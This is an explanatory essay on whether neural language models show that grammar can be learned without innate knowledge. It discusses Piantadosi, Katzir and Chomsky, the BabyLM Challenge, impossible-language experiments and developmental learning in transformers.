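Mathematics gives a reason to doubt that a learner could find a grammar from correct examples alone. For example, the languages in a family might differ only in how many times a speaker may say "very" before "good". One language allows it at most once, another at most twice, and so on, and one has no limit. If a learner guesses that there is no limit when the real limit is five, every phrase she hears will fit her guess, so nothing will correct her. If she instead always guesses that the limit is the highest number she has heard so far, she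 will never learn the language without a limit. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no strategy works for every language in such a family if the examples can come in any order.

A learner can escape this problem by noticing what she does not hear. Suppose that in the language without a limit, one phrase in a hundred would contain more than five "very"s. The chance of hearing none in a thousand independent phrases would be

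0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

A learner who hears a thousand phrases without a particular construction has good reason to think that the language limits its use. Language models learn from absence in much the same way, because raising the probability of the word that came next lowers the probability of the others. In 2007 Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi proved that an ideal learner could learn any language that a computer could generate, as long as the examples come from a suitable probability distribution.

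Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, point out that this ideal learner must make calculations that no computer can complete. As far as they know, every method that can learn all computable languages needs an impractical amount of time and data, so a practical learner has to consider a smaller range of possibilities. This is a good argument that a learner needs some preferences, but it doesn't show that those preferences must concern language.

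### Piantadosi and his critics

The cognitive scientist Piantadosi (2024) makes the most forceful case for Hinton's side in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, a chapter that drew replies in 2023, before its formal publication. He points out that language models learned most of the important constructions even though engineers built in none of the principles that Chomsky's followers considered necessary. He thinks this essentially settles the poverty-of-the-stimulus dispute.

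The accordion sentence comes from Piantadosi, who asked ChatGPT to turn it into a question "asking if the accordion is in the rain". ChatGPT moved the right "is", but this is a weak test because his instruction already explained what the question should ask. He also refers to more careful experiments by others, and the fluent output of current models leaves little doubt that they can form such questions.

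Piantadosi also answers Chomsky's old argument that a child cannot learn the values of a billion parameters in a childhood of a hundred million seconds. A single sentence with the subject before the verb can adjust millions of connections at once, all in the direction that makes this order more probable. Most of the brain's connections therefore need not be innate just because they far outnumber the seconds in a lifetime.

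In *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Katzir (2023) accepts that a learner with suitable biases could acquire grammar from enough data, but objects that people and models learn different things from the same amount. He illustrates this with a rule that the linguist John Ross described in 1967. English speakers can say "the book that Ann bought and that Ben will write about". Both halves have a gap where "the book" would normally go, after "bought" and after "about". Filling only the second gap makes the phrase ungrammatical, as in "the book that Ann bought and that Ben will write about his holiday". Given a similar pair in April 2023, GPT-4 preferred the ungrammatical version. Four other models that Katzir and two colleagues tested in 2022 also failed.

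The exchange with GPT-4 is weak evidence, since a model's answers about sentences often disagree with the probabilities it assigns to those sentences. The tests of four models are better evidence, but they are old. A newer model passing them would not persuade Katzir, because it would have been trained on even more text. His objection is reasonable if the question is how children learn, and it means that a proper test of his view requires models trained on only as much language as a person encounters.

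Katzir also argues from patterns shared by the world's languages. No known language has a word like "every" or "most", say "gleeb", that makes "gleeb boys smoke" mean that there are more boys than smokers. The meaning isn't difficult, since English can express it with the verb "outnumber". Katzir thinks that innate biases explain such gaps and that language models lack these biases. Piantadosi suggests that ease of learning or efficient communication could explain these gaps instead. Katzir answers that nobody has yet derived this pattern from such pressures. The pattern is still a puzzle, but that is only modest evidence for an innate rule.

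Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023) present Chomsky's side of the dispute in *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language*, a short commentary on a paper about models of vision. They deny that children learn grammar by gradually adjusting to statistics. In their view, universal grammar offers a limited set of options, and children quickly choose among them after hearing a few revealing sentences. If they are right, a network that learns gradually from billions of sentences is a poor model of a child, even if it ends up with perfect English.

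They add that nobody has any idea how a trained network does what it does. That claim was too strong even in 2023, and researchers have since changed the verb endings a model produces by adding a pattern for "plural" to its internal activity.

### Thirty thousand years of listening

Kodner and his colleagues estimate that children hear at most about ten million words a year. The table compares this with what some models read, counting words and pieces of words together:

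| Learner | Amount of language | Time needed at ten million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Child aged three | at most 30 million | 3 years |
| Child aged ten | at most 100 million | 10 years |
| BERT, a 2019 model | 3.3 billion | 330 years |
| GPT-3, a 2020 model | 300 billion | 30,000 years |
| Typical large model now | trillions | over 100,000 years |

Piantadosi agrees that this is probably the most important limitation of the models as an account of how children learn. He adds that much of the training may have little to do with grammar. A 2021 study by Zhang and others suggested that models learn most features of grammar from 10 to 100 million words, and that the rest of their training mainly teaches them other things, such as facts about the world. If so, models can learn most features of grammar from about as much language as a ten-year-old has encountered.

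Kodner and his colleagues doubt the tests behind such findings because a network can often pass them by exploiting accidental regularities in the sentences. Results on BLiMP, which pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, support their doubt. Simple programs that are not thought to have a grammar matched networks trained on about as many words as a child hears.

### Training a network on what a child hears

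Since 2023, researchers have competed to train the best model on a child-sized amount of language. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) explains the motive: children need less than 100 million words, whereas large models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many. The competition has one track with a limit of 100 million words and another with a limit of 10 million. The organisers supply a collection of texts, though entrants may choose their own:

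| Source | Words (millions) |
|---|---|
| Speech to and by young children | 29 |
| Children's stories | 26 |
| Film subtitles | 20 |
| Wikipedia in simple English | 15 |
| Conversations between adults | 9 |

The best entries in the first round did better than some leading large models on tests of grammar. This supports Piantadosi's prediction that learning from so little would be possible "with small architectural tweaks". Kodner and his colleagues had doubted that engineers would ever take much interest in small amounts of data, but the competition is now in its fourth year. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition has added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

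But the successful entries do not learn much like children. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that many teams tried presenting the text in a helpful order, such as from simple to complex, but the most effective entries instead changed the design of the network or the task it trained on. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the winner on standard language tasks in the 10-million-word track, which learned by filling in hidden words and adjusted which words to hide as training went on. Unlike a child, who hears the words of a sentence in order, such a network can use the words after a gap as well as those before it.

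Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, identify other differences. That winner's training text contained no speech addressed to children. The winner of the previous round used equal parts of the BabyLM texts, educational web pages and a collection called Cosmopedia, and only about a tenth of the total was child-directed speech. A language model generated Cosmopedia, so the winner was learning partly from the output of a system trained on far more language than any child hears.

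The word limit also doesn't show how often a network sees each word. The third round allowed ten passes through the text, so a network in the larger track could process a billion words. The organisers had defended repeated passes in earlier rounds, arguing that people remember what they have heard and can keep learning from it. Bazin and her colleagues reply that this assumes a lot about how children learn. A child remembers some sentences, but it is hard to believe that she replays all of them ten times.

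Bazin and colleagues conclude that models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of text generally score below humans on grammar tests. Making the text more like what children hear has had mixed effects. These results are evidence that networks and children learn differently, but not that the difference is an innate grammar. Children also have caregivers who point at things, respond to what they say and talk about what both of them can see, while networks that learn from text do not.

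The most direct test uses questions like the one about the accordion. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on 9.6 million words from transcripts of conversations with children, roughly a year's worth of language. The networks learned to predict the text reasonably well, but when forming questions from longer sentences, they behaved more as if they had learned to move the first "is" than the main one. Children get these questions right, so the result supports the view that they bring something to the task that these networks lack. This could still be an interest in meaning, since a child who wants to know whether the accordion is out in the rain has a clue about which "is" to move.

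### What a network brings to the text

Random connection strengths do not make a network a blank slate. Its design gives it an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations to others that fit the same data. Kodner and his colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni that shows this clearly. They trained several kinds of network on a small set of examples that fitted two rules, one based on hierarchical structure and one on linear order. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, chose the hierarchical rule. So did an older kind with *attention*, a mechanism that lets a network draw on any earlier part of its input. The same older kind without attention chose the linear rule. (Yedetore's transformers leaned towards linear order, so the choice also depends on the material.)

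Hinton is therefore right that nobody gives the models knowledge of English, but wrong if he means that they start with no preferences. Piantadosi accepts that any model will have "certain tendencies and biases". Kodner and his colleagues ask what such biases are, if not a form of universal grammar. This stretches the term too far, because if every bias counts as universal grammar, no successful learner could be evidence against it. Engineers also use transformers to classify images and predict the shapes of proteins, so their biases are hardly specific to language.

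Researchers can also give a network a bias deliberately. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (2025) began with a program that generates small artificial languages and favours simple ones. They trained a network briefly on a few strings from one language, then tested it on new strings from that language. Next, they adjusted the network's starting connection strengths so that the same brief training would have produced better results on the new strings. After they repeated this process with many thousands of languages, the starting strengths favoured the kinds of pattern the program tends to generate.

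The resulting network could learn a new artificial language from a few examples, which ordinary networks do badly. McCoy and Griffiths then trained it on English speech to children, and it learned some aspects of English grammar. Its advantage over an ordinary network was much smaller on English, so the bias was not enough to make a network learn English like a child.

Their method does show that built-in help needn't take the form of written rules. The network's head start consists entirely of connection strengths, which is how Hinton thinks the brain stores knowledge. So Chomsky could be right that children start with a bias towards certain grammars, even if Hinton is right about how the brain stores a grammar. But Katzir points out that anyone who builds linguists' findings into a network is using linguistics to design the model, not replacing linguistics with it.

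### Languages that no one could speak

If networks have biases, are they the same as people's? Chomsky has argued that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, and so reveal nothing about human language. An impossible language is one with rules that no human language uses, such as a rule that depends on counting words.

Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by altering the BabyLM texts and training small GPT-2 models on the results. They altered English in three main ways:

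- **Shuffling.** They rearranged the words of each sentence. In one version the order was random. In another, all sentences of the same length got the same rearrangement, so a perfect learner could undo it.
- **Reversing.** They put a marker at a random place in the sentence and reversed everything after it, or reversed the whole sentence.
- **Counting.** They replaced the ending of a verb with a separate marker four words later. "She cleans the old wooden floor daily" would become "She clean the old wooden floor S daily", where S stands for the singular ending.

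They compared the models using *perplexity*, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions, and randomly shuffled text was the hardest to learn. Results for the counting languages were much closer to those for English, but the models still predicted the marker better when it came directly after the verb than when it came four words later.

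These results refute the claim that models learn everything equally easily, but they are weaker evidence that models share human biases. Random shuffling destroys information, so any learner would find the next word harder to predict. The counting result also has a simple explanation. The marker depends on the verb and its subject, and it is easier to predict when those words are close to it. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the experiment does not compare a rule based on counting with one based on phrase structure. Placing a marker directly after the verb requires neither counting nor phrase structure. A better comparison would put the marker at the end of a phrase in one language and after a fixed number of words in the other, with similar average distances in both.

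Two other studies in 2025 extended the experiment beyond English and came to different conclusions. Xiulin Yang and colleagues, in *Anything Goes?*, trained models on 12 languages and on impossible versions made by altering them. In most cases, the models learned a real language more easily than its own impossible versions, but they learned some impossible languages more easily than some real ones. Imry Ziv, Katzir and colleagues, in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, tested a wider set of languages and alterations. Their models learned the real and impossible versions equally easily in most cases, and no measure reliably separated all the real languages from all the impossible ones.

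The disagreement is partly about what to expect from a model with a human-like bias. Real languages differ in many ways that affect perplexity, such as how much information each word carries, so even a model with this bias may not learn every real language more easily than every impossible one. But it should learn a real language more easily than the same language with an impossible rule added. Ziv and his colleagues found that the models they tested often did not. Together the studies suggest that small transformers have a weak bias towards language-like patterns, which depends on how a researcher alters the language to make it impossible.

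It is also unclear whether people are unable to learn "impossible" rules. Bever and colleagues say that humans, like networks, can master both possible and impossible rules. They cite a 2003 brain-imaging experiment by Mariacristina Musso and others, in which people learned real rules from a foreign language and invented rules that depended on a word's position. Only the real rules engaged Broca's area, a region important for language, while the invented ones engaged areas for general problem-solving. Perplexity could never reveal a difference like this. But the learners were adults who already spoke a language with ordinary rules, so their brains may treat such rules differently because of that experience.

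### Broad patterns before narrow ones

Two learners can also end up with the same grammar after learning its parts in different orders. Many researchers think children learn to use particular words and phrases, such as "kick", before they learn general patterns, such as the one for action verbs. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, tested whether transformers do the same.

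Researchers invented a grammar with four main classes of word, M, N, P and Q, which always came in that order. Each class had 40 words. Some classes had paired subclasses, so that a word from one half of P could precede only words from one half of Q. Those halves were split again into quarters. The researchers saved a copy of a very small transformer every thousand steps as it learned. By step 24,000 it had separated the P words from the Q words but had not distinguished any subclasses. It had separated the halves by step 69,000 and the quarters by step 134,000.

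A hundred more models followed the same course. Early in training, they gave some combinations that never occurred a higher probability than some that did. These mistakes were orderly in that a model might choose a Q word from the wrong quarter, but it did not put an N or P word where a Q word belonged.

So these networks generalise too widely at first and then narrow down, whereas a child seems to start narrow and widen. English-speaking children do overgeneralise when they say "comed", but often after a period of saying "came". This contrast may be partly due to the invented grammar, which had 170 words, including ten fillers. Learning that a Q word comes next cuts the possible next words from 170 to 40, while each later distinction only halves them, to 20 and then to 10. A learner that makes the biggest improvement first would therefore learn the broad category before the finer distinctions.

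The grammar also included nearly every permitted combination once, so there were no common phrases to memorise. In English, a learner meets "little red" far more often than most pairs of adjectives, and could learn that pair before forming any class of colour words. Similarly, Rumelhart and McClelland's network, which first trained on a few very common verbs, learned "came" before it produced "comed". Whether a network first learns general patterns or specific words and phrases may therefore depend heavily on which examples it is trained on first and how often they appear.

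### A possible route and the human one

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, take a position between Piantadosi's and Chomsky's. They think linguists still need theories of grammar to explain why languages have the structures they do, but would be foolish to ignore language models, which learn so much of that structure. They describe the models as "working proofs of concept" for theories in which grammar is a matter of degree and comes from use.

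Predictions about what no statistical learner could do have held up poorly. As late as 2015, a group of linguists including Chomsky argued that statistical methods could not by themselves distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" Models have since learned a good deal about such constructions, though they still make mistakes with them.

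Some critics of this middle position answer that a neural network's success with language is uninformative because a network can approximate almost any pattern. They compare networks to the epicycles in Ptolemy's astronomy, layered circles that didn't explain planetary motion because they could reproduce any motion at all. The comparison would be fair if the only question were what a network can represent, but researchers have also found differences in what networks learn from a limited amount of text. Transformers and older networks drew different rules from the same examples, and Kallini's models learned English more easily than shuffled English.

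Bazin and her colleagues raise a more serious difficulty. A network and a child are different systems, and every comparison between them rests on assumptions about which differences matter. A network's success shows that grammar can be learned from text, but not that children learn it the same way. If a network fails, another network might still succeed, or children might be using information that was not in the text. Evidence that children learn the same way would have to come from children, for instance from finding that they make the same mistakes as the network after hearing the same sentences.

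Adjective order is not a promising case for innate grammar. Children hear phrases like "little red" and "big blue" every day, so they have plenty of evidence that size comes before colour. They have less evidence about which "is" to move when turning a statement into a question. Hinton may well be right that children need no innate knowledge to learn adjective order. To show that they need none for the rest of English, he would need a network that learns a much harder construction from much less text.
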